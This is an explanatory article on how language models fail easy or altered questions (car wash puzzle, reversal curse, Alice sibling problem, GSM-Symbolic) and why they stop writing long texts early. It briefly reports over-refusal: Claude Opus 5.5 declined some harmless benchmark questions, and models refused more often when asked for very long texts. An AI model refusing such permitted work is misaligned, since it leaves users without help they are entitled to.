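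The results for o3 are harder to interpret because it shows no drop on the 64 items but a clear one on the full set. The two sets of scores are also inconsistent. Human graders found that o3 solved 85 of the 97 original puzzles. At most 33 of those can be outside the group of 64, so o3 should have solved at least 52 of the 64, or 81%, but its score on them was 73%. The scores must come from different runs or different grading, so it is unclear how much the familiar wording affected o3.

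### The car wash question

UNPUZZLES depends on particular famous texts, but a familiar pattern can also be a general rule of thumb, such as walking when the destination is close. In February 2026, a Mastodon user said they wanted to wash their car and asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). They should have recommended driving, since the car has to be there.

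Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to many more models. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 correctly chose driving. When each model answered ten more times, only five chose driving every time, and 33 never did. GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten.

One of the 11 initial successes came from Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity. Its reasoning was that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In all ten later runs, it gave the same reasoning but concluded that the user should walk.

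*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) attributes such errors to a default towards walking, which models learn from the many situations in which walking to a nearby place is sensible. The benchmark includes five questions of this type, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away where someone will repair your boat. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on them, and GPT-4o scored zero. Tang argues that the models know a car must be present to be washed but fail to use that knowledge. In one of Wunderlich's examples, which fits this account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, and then chose walking.

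#### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the need for the car each affect the answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network so that anyone can run it and read off its token probabilities. For each prompt they computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They tried 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

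If a model treats the car's presence as a strict requirement, its car wash score should be negative at every distance, and Li and colleagues expect the curve to be flat. If the requirement is only one influence among several, the car wash score should fall with distance in the same way as the coffee score, but from a lower starting point:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative number. All seven models followed this second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

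For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1 in favour of walking. The need for the car greatly reduced the preference for walking, but not nearly enough to reverse it. The model still favoured walking to the car wash at 1 kilometre and switched to driving only at 2 kilometres.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, favouring driving to the car wash at every distance. It had little preference for walking even when coffee was 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so an average shift of −2.5 was enough to produce the right answer. When the errand was replacing a flat tyre at a nearby shop, the shift was only −0.5, and the model favoured walking at the shortest distance. In Wunderlich's test, where models gave reasons for their choice, it chose driving only once in ten attempts.

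A long distance is a second good reason to drive, so a sloping curve isn't a fault in itself. The size of the shift is better evidence of a fault. Walking to the car wash won't get the car washed at any distance, so the need to bring the car should outweigh every preference for walking, but in six of the seven models it didn't. The method is limited because the models had to choose immediately, without writing any reasoning first.

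### Questions with and without a hidden constraint

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to find out how widespread the problem is. Its main questions combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated constraint that should overrule it. On the 142 basic questions where the constraint applies, 14 models averaged 84.2% accuracy. They did worst on "presence" questions, where an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. Accuracy on these was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of constraint. In 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

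These scores can overstate how well a model reasons, though. A model that always recommends driving will get the car wash question right even if the need for the car has no effect on its answer. Asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card would reveal this, because walking is the sensible choice in that case. HOB includes questions of this kind, and average accuracy on them was 73.9%. But the two versions of a question differed in length by about ten words on average, so something other than the missing constraint could have caused the errors.

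Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, which has 100 pairs of nearly identical questions. Each pair has an Active version, in which the hidden constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which a small edit to one fact eliminates it. In one pair, the only edit changes a couch to a lamp. The couch is too heavy to carry, but the lamp isn't, so the better action changes.

Ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two options. Let p_A be the share of Active answers that pick the option the constraint requires, and let p_R be the share of Removed answers that pick the same option, which is now the wrong one. Selectivity is the difference:

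S = p_A − p_R

A model that is always right has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that always picks the cautious option has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0, even though it would get full marks on a test with only Active questions. Random guessing also gives S = 0 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.000, the best score of the ten on the Active questions. But it also chose the constrained option in 18.4% of its Removed answers, so

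S = 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816

which puts it fourth. Counting its most frequent answer to each question, Opus responded correctly to both versions in 81 scenarios and picked the constrained option both times in the other 19. It never missed a constraint that applied, so all its errors came from acting on constraints that weren't there. The table shows six of the ten models, with a separate column for Active questions about presence.

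| | p_A | p_R | S | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – |

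Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters, but the best models came too close to the human score for the difference to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for Opus, 0.74 to 0.89, includes the human score. That score is also somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep. The gaps for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout are much too large for either problem to explain.

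GPT-5.4 makes both kinds of error, and its missed constraints are in the presence column. It chose correctly in 47% of its answers to the Active presence questions and in all its answers to the other Active questions.

#### Whether the question is ambiguous

Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away might only want to know whether such a short drive is worthwhile. Wunderlich had a survey company put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Almost three in ten chose walking, so a model that does the same may be responding to an unclear question. Careless clicking could explain some of the human answers, since people had only two buttons and no chance to explain their choice.

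CORE-100 reduces this problem in two ways. First, Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the better action in each version, and raters could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither". Of 141 candidates, 100 passed this and the other checks. Second, each scenario's versions are paired, so any general leaning towards one option raises or lowers p_A and p_R together and largely cancels out of S.

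This doesn't show that the original question was sound, because HOB's own car wash scenario failed human validation even after a rewrite. The list of failed candidates doesn't record which check it failed. Sixteen other presence scenarios did pass. In one of them, someone wants new tyres put on their car at a shop across the street, and the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for errors like this, because the raters agreed on the answer.

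### Knowing a fact and using it

If models already contain the knowledge that a car must be at the car wash, a reminder should help them more than an irrelevant remark of the same length. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a clause to the Active questions. To the couch question, for example, they added either that the couch was far too heavy to carry or, as a control, that it had a light gray cover. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7 compared with the control. It made little difference to models that already accounted for nearly every constraint.

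In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap with 1,145 tasks that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each task includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the premise most often, in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1 recognized the problem but went ahead anyway on 44% of the tasks.

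Those figures are weak evidence about everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only prompts that a strong model had already failed. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the premise in 44.5% of their tasks, although it made no errors on the Active half of CORE-100.

Wu and colleagues found that models that had failed a task could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it directly. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the model already has. That is plausible, but a direct question also identifies the relevant fact, and picking out that fact is a large part of the original task.

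*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured prompt got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend driving to the car wash in 100 of 100 attempts, each time mentioning that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, the success rate fell to 0% with one such prompt and 30% with another. The study used only this question, where driving is correct, so the perfect score doesn't rule out that the prompt makes the model recommend driving even when walking makes more sense.

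Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three prompts on four models and scoring them on CORE-100 pairs. They asked the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity slightly, by 0.041.

GPT-5.4's results show that a simpler test can be misleading. Telling the model to list the necessary conditions raised the share of HOB prompts it answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered the model's selectivity by 0.044, because the model applied more constraints that weren't there. The two benchmarks use different question formats, which may also contribute to the conflict.

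A fourth prompt had a much larger effect on DeepSeek-R1. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. p_R rose by 0.31 and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, but accuracy on the Active questions hardly changed, so a test with only those questions would have shown almost none of this effect.

### Facts learned in one order

In the reversal curse, a model often recalls a fact only when the question follows the order of the training text. The usual shorthand, "A is B" and "B is A", is imprecise because swapping two names can change the meaning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to use the correct inverse relation. For example, if A is the father of B, then B is a child of A.

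Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated the effect with invented people, so that the model couldn't have met the facts before. They gave GPT-3 further training on sentences such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The training set had 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. The researchers then asked questions in both orders:

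| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked the question in reverse order, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so there was no sign that it had partly learned the reverse. Larger models and more paraphrases didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible.

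The way models learn probably explains this. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more likely after the name, but it doesn't necessarily make the name more likely after the title.

The effect also seems to appear with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given those parents' names, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training text, and the company may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But base models without such training also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

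The reversal curse doesn't apply to facts in the prompt. GPT-4 could easily work out "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. A reasoning model might therefore get around the problem by first writing out the fact in the order it learned it. But when asked who Pfeiffer's son is, it would have to think of Tom Cruise before it could check the answer.

#### Order or meaning

One possible cause is that models don't understand how relations such as "father" and "son" fit together. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of order by training small models from scratch on invented families. Suppose the training text contains only "A is the father of B". They could then ask two questions:

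- "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it still goes from A to B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the relation from the training text, but goes from B to A.

With a suitable amount of training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like the first but did far worse on questions like the second. If they didn't understand the relations, the first question should have been the difficult one. The gap was about the same for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn.

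Forward and reverse accuracy were almost equal for facts about people's jobs, which appeared in the training text in both orders. They were also almost equal in a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the order of the facts causes most of the failure. Their models were small and trained on sentences built from templates. The team didn't measure the gap in a model trained on ordinary text, so the result supports the same explanation for GPT-4 but doesn't prove it.

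Training a model on a fact in both orders teaches it that fact in both directions, but doesn't teach it to reverse other facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both orders and tested them on facts that had appeared in only one order. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the reversed questions stayed near zero.

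They then changed the training examples by adding a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the complete sentence. When the hidden words included the name, the model had to learn to predict it from the rest of the sentence. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on reversed questions about fictional celebrities, but only to 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When the training never hid the name, accuracy was zero on both.

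Even the successful models seem to store the two directions as separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the network's internal activity for a fact and its reverse and found the two far apart. They also found no consistent transformation from one to the other, although their method could detect only linear relationships.

However, reversed sentences may not be necessary. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data of a billion-parameter model. Its success rate on reversal tasks rose from near zero to 50%.

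## Inconsistent answers to easy questions

Researchers wrote the altered riddles and the car wash question to trigger a particular mistake. Models also get straightforward questions wrong, sometimes on only one attempt in six, or in only one of several equivalent versions. A model can make these errors and still have a high average score. Users can learn to avoid a few questions that a model always fails, but they have to check every answer if its errors are random.

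Comparing pass@k (at least one of k attempts is right) with pass^k (all k attempts are right) helps to tell these cases apart. Each comparison covers only one wording of a question, so a tester also needs several versions of each question.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both methods. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that need the same skill and should be equally hard, although the answers can differ.

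One seed shows a sentence in coloured letters, and the model has to name the colour of the second letter in each word. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, or the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Tasks in other families include counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them. Of the 136 families, 79 use images and 57 are text only. The models had no access to search, code or other tools.

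Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. If a model gets c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ of its six answers right on the four prompts in a family, its score for the family is

family pass^4 = [C(c₁, 4) / C(6, 4)] × [C(c₂, 4) / C(6, 4)] × [C(c₃, 4) / C(6, 4)] × [C(c₄, 4) / C(6, 4)]

This is the chance that all 16 answers are right if you randomly draw four of the six answers to each of a family's four prompts. The overall score is the average over the 136 families. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, so a prompt contributes a factor of 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are right, 1/15 if four are right and 0 otherwise. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores only 1/3 for that family.

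The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%. Small differences in average accuracy became large ones on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families. (It also refused to answer some of these harmless questions, which cost it 4.4 points.)

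#### What independent errors would give

Any model that makes errors will do worse when it has to be right 16 times in a row. The table compares the measured scores with two predictions to show whether the errors follow a pattern. The first prediction is the model's average pass^4 on single prompts raised to the fourth power, which assumes that failures on different prompts in a family are unrelated. The second is pass@1 raised to the sixteenth power, which assumes that all 16 answers are unrelated. All figures are percentages.

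| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Predicted, prompts unrelated | Predicted, all answers unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 84 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 77 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 70 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 59 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 8 | under 1 |

The measured scores are far above those in the last column, so a model's errors are concentrated on certain prompts. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pass@4 on single prompts was 97.9% and whose pass^4 was 97.5%, so it got about 11 of the 544 prompts wrong on nearly every run and almost all the others right every time.

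The measured family scores are only slightly above the predictions in the column that treats prompts as unrelated. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scored 80.5% against a prediction of 77.4%. If a model lacked a skill, it would tend to fail several prompts in the same family, and its family score would be well above the prediction. Among the 12 best models, most families with any wrong answer had only one prompt that the model got wrong, and it got the other three right on all six runs, so a model that misreads one coloured sign can usually read the others.

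Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. They base this on family pass@4, the chance that at least one of 16 answers across the family is right, which was 99.3% or higher for the top 12. This standard is lenient because a model that can read three of the four signs but never the fourth still scores 100%. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and it is at least as natural to say that the model can't do those.

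#### Images and text

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, sorted the errors by cause. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and chose the same cause in 84% of cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

Models were more reliable on text than on images. The nine best scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. Extra reasoning also helped much more with text. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 30 tokens of reasoning per answer at its low reasoning setting and about 6,600 at its high one. From the low setting to the high one, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A model can recheck a calculation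 by writing it out, but more reasoning probably helps little if it has misread the image.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question that had been altered, the kind of error UNPUZZLES was designed to provoke. Models, mostly the smallest ones, also failed 132 times on simple text procedures. In 42 of these failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

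#### Questions selected for difficulty

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar rule to the variants, with seven models. Because this filtering removed easy questions that the models always answered correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4%, probably has a much lower error rate on ordinary easy questions than the roughly 8% it had on the benchmark. The benchmark provides no way to estimate that lower rate.

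The selection also makes progress harder to measure. GPT-5.5, one of the five models, scored 51.7%, but some of the questions may be in the benchmark only because GPT-5.5 failed them. Its 41-point gap to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably overstates the improvement. Comparisons among the 18 main models are fairer, since 16 of them came out after the questions were finished.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people tried each seed without calculators or other aids, typically taking about a minute. They were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final benchmark. This overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four people solved. The best models are more accurate than a typical rater on a single attempt. No one person answered all four prompts repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with 92.4%.

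The raters also did not try the variants. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. Reviewers had checked that the variant was clear and its answer correct, but without human attempts it is hard to know whether it was as easy as the rest of the family.

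### Changing the numbers in a question

The prompts in these families differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which detail made a model fail. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed much less between prompts in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They used a question known as the Alice in Wonderland problem: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

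The researchers tried four pairs of small numbers for Alice's brothers and sisters, with at least 30 attempts at each. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Testing only the first pair, even dozens of times, would have made GPT-4 look almost perfect. Across all four pairs, GPT-4 averaged 48%, GPT-4o 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most other models did much worse.

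The swings are partly due to the sampling method. Nezhurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which pushes success rates towards 0 or 1, though they report the same overall pattern at other settings. The versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters are mentioned first, so the numbers may not be the only cause. Neither difference should affect how often a model answers correctly if it has understood the question.

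To check for a more basic weakness, the researchers kept the description of the family but changed the question to how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had scored close to zero on the original question did well on these. The total number of girls is M + 1, the same as the original answer, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. The models probably left Alice out when counting her brother's sisters.

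In *Alice in Wonderland*, an earlier version of the study, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) added the sentence "Alice is female", although the word "she" had already made this clear. Average scores rose but still varied widely between number pairs.

#### New wordings and newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the question became public, and solved all four versions almost every time. It did much worse on an unpublished version in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original question had leaked into its training data. To test whether leakage could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of the original. Its success rate rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the one with Alice and Bob. Leakage is therefore a plausible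 explanation for Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

Reasoning models did better, but their results were still uneven. On a version of the question about male and female friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, and its scores varied widely between number pairs. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek's written reasoning got only 0.3% on the same question, despite scoring 94.3% on MATH-500, a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little and averaged above 70% across the friends question and two harder ones. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the results don't show whether current models still fail this way. The researchers also acknowledge that their variations aren't diverse enough.

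#### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school mathematics. They turned each problem into a template and filled it with new names and numbers to produce 50 test sets of 100 questions each. Models' scores varied between sets, and the best and worst scores for Google's Gemma2-9B were more than 12 points apart. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. The researchers took these results as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

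The spread alone is weak evidence for that, because a test with only 100 questions is noisy. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each question would, by luck alone, score about 18 points higher on the best of 50 sets than on the worst. The drop in average score is more informative. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered sets, perhaps because the originals had leaked into training data. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, which might have been slightly easier, and the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that GSM-Symbolic provides no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models.

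Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and substantially even for o1-preview. For some models, accuracy didn't recover when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same problem without the remark. These results show a weakness in models from 2024 that changing names or numbers wouldn't have revealed.

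### Easy mistakes and research mathematics

In 2026, AI also had major successes in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers. Yet some of the best models still miscount objects in a picture.

These results are compatible, partly because a proof checker can reject failed attempts until one succeeds, while someone who asks for a simple count usually has no such checker.

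The contrast is good evidence that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, people did best on the vision questions and models did worst on them. The contrast is much weaker evidence that models can't reason, because most of the failures came from misread images, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and rule-following questions. The mistakes don't cast doubt on the proofs, because a computer checks each step.

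## Why models stop writing too soon

When a user asks for a 10,000-word article and gets 1,800 words, the cause is more often the model's training than the provider's output cap. The model has learned to end answers at about that length, so it produces its stop token long before it reaches the cap. A model that keeps writing may begin to repeat itself, so the amount of good text it can produce is also limited. Raising one of these three limits doesn't necessarily raise the others.

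### Output caps

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, introduced in November 2023, had a context window of 128,000 tokens, enough for a fairly long novel. It could write at most 4,096 tokens in one answer, or about 3,000 words. A user could paste in the whole novel but couldn't get a full translation of it in a single answer.

Caps have risen a lot since then. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cap of 128,000 tokens for all four of the company's latest models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same cap for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. Google allows 65,536 tokens for its general-purpose Gemini 3 models. That is also the default for Gemini 4, according to AI Toolbox (2026), a seller of browser extensions for chatbots.

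| Model | Context window (tokens) | Output cap (tokens) | Cap as share of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 4,096 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,048,576 | 8,192 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | 32,000 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | 13% |

The number of words that fit under a token cap depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with the company's current method, compared with about 750,000 with the previous one. A cap of 128,000 tokens therefore allows about 71,000 words, down from 96,000. A model's written reasoning usually counts towards the cap too, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

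A cap on output length is partly a choice about how to run the service. Anthropic lets several models, including Claude Opus 5, write up to 300,000 tokens when a developer submits requests in a batch and waits for the results, but only up to 128,000 when they have to respond immediately.

The lowest of the current caps, 65,536 tokens, is far above what most people ask for. It is about 39,000 to 52,000 words by Google's estimate of 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. If a current model returns 1,500 words when the user wanted 5,000, the cap is very unlikely to be the reason.

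### How the stop token sets the length

Suppose the stop token had the same probability h at every step. The chance that an answer ends at exactly the nth token would be

P(length = n) = (1 − h)^(n − 1) × h

and the average length, counting the stop token, would be 1/h. With h = 0.001, answers would average 1,000 tokens, and fewer than 1% would get past 5,000 (0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007). An average of 10,000 tokens would need h = 0.0001. Small differences in this probability therefore have a large effect on length.

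Real answers don't behave like this. With h fixed at 0.001, almost 10% of them would end within the first 100 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. In practice h depends on the text so far. The stop token is extremely unlikely halfway through a sentence, somewhat likelier at the end of a paragraph, and very likely after a closing line such as "I hope this helps". If hᵢ is its probability at step i, the chance that the answer continues past n tokens is

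(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Suppose a user wants 20 paragraphs, and the model has a 5% chance of stopping at the end of each one and no chance of stopping anywhere else. It will reach the twentieth paragraph 38% of the time (0.95^19). But if the tenth paragraph begins with "In conclusion", the probability of stopping after it might be 90%, so those two words largely determine where the answer ends, a hundred words before the stop token appears.

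The decoding method also affects when a model stops. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the stop token only when it is more probable than every other token, so a steady 5% chance of stopping would never end the answer. The model stops only when the text looks like it has reached an ending, and it learns from its training examples what endings look like and when to expect them.

### The 2,000-word ceiling

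In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much models write before stopping. They wrote eight instructions, half in English and half in Chinese, such as a request for an article on the history of the Roman Empire. They requested each one at six lengths, from 1,000 to 30,000 words. They tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, with each model's output cap set to its maximum.

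Every model's average output levelled off at around 2,000 words. The average fell when requests went above 10,000 words, because the models refused more often. The researchers checked that no answer had been cut off by the length cap, so the models were ending their answers themselves. In WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, more than 1% of prompts explicitly ask for answers longer than this ceiling.

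Bai and colleagues suspected that models stop too soon because the examples used in instruction tuning rarely contain answers of more than 2,000 words. To test this, they made three versions of a set of 180,000 sample conversations, removing answers above a different length from each. They then trained a copy of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight base model, on each version and asked the copies for texts of 500 to 4,000 words.

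| Longest answer left in the training data | Share of examples left | Longest answers from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence because their training sets differ by only about 3,400 examples out of 180,000. The second model's longest answers were still twice as long. The 500-word version is harder to interpret because it also lost more than a quarter of its examples.

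The experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of text type. Long answers are more likely to be essays and reports, so removing them may also have removed most of the examples of how to write an essay. Either way, the cause is the tuning data rather than the network's capacity, because the base model's original training had already included far longer documents.

The length limit also tends to pass from one model to the next, because developers often use an existing model to write the sample answers for training a new one. If the existing model stops at 2,000 words, its samples do too.

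### AgentWrite and the LongWriter models

Bai and colleagues designed AgentWrite to get longer samples from a model with a 2,000-word ceiling by splitting each task into parts that fit below it. The model first outlines its response to the user's request, giving the content and word count of each paragraph. In the Roman Empire example, the first paragraph covers the empire's origins in 700 words and the fifteenth sums up its history in 500. The model then writes the paragraphs one at a time. Each prompt includes everything written so far, so that the next paragraph can follow on from it.

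AgentWrite increased the length of GPT-4o's longest texts from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Some prompts asked for 30,000, and the outline may be one reason the texts fell short. If all 15 paragraphs in the paper's example outline were 500 to 800 words long, like the ones it shows, the article would have at most 12,000 words.

The method requires extra processing because the model rereads all the earlier text before writing each part. For an article in 15 equal parts, it processes 105 parts' worth of its own writing (0 + 1 + … + 14). Bai and colleagues also tried having the model write all the parts at the same time, each without seeing the others. The resulting texts were slightly closer to the requested length but less coherent.

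They then used AgentWrite with GPT-4o to produce a training set of 6,000 long answers. Half of the requests, mostly in Chinese, came from the developers of GLM-4, and the other half, mostly in English, came from WildChat. The answers ran from 2,000 to 32,000 words, with most below 10,000. They made up about 3% of the total when mixed with the 180,000 ordinary examples.

Bai and colleagues also changed the training procedure to give every token equal weight. If every example counts equally instead, a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token answer, and models trained that way did worse on long tasks.

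After training on the combined set, GLM-4-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single answer. A copy of GLM-4-9B trained without the 6,000 long examples produced less than a third of the requested length when asked for more than 4,000 words. Fewer than 100 of the new examples had 20,000 words or more. Bai and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the new limit.

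LongWriter concludes that "all you need is data with extended output", but one of its own experiments contradicts this. A model invented an instruction that each of 6,000 long texts from the web and other pretraining sources might answer, and another model was trained on those pairs. The texts were between 2,000 and 32,000 words long, like the paper's main training examples, but the resulting model was no better at long requests than one trained without any long examples.

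Bai and colleagues blame messy source texts and invented instructions that didn't resemble what users type. The second explanation fits the account of the stop token above, because the model learns when to stop for a particular kind of prompt. Long answers to unusual prompts may do little to change how it responds to ordinary ones. But the experiment changed both the texts and the instructions, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

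### Whether the longer text is any good

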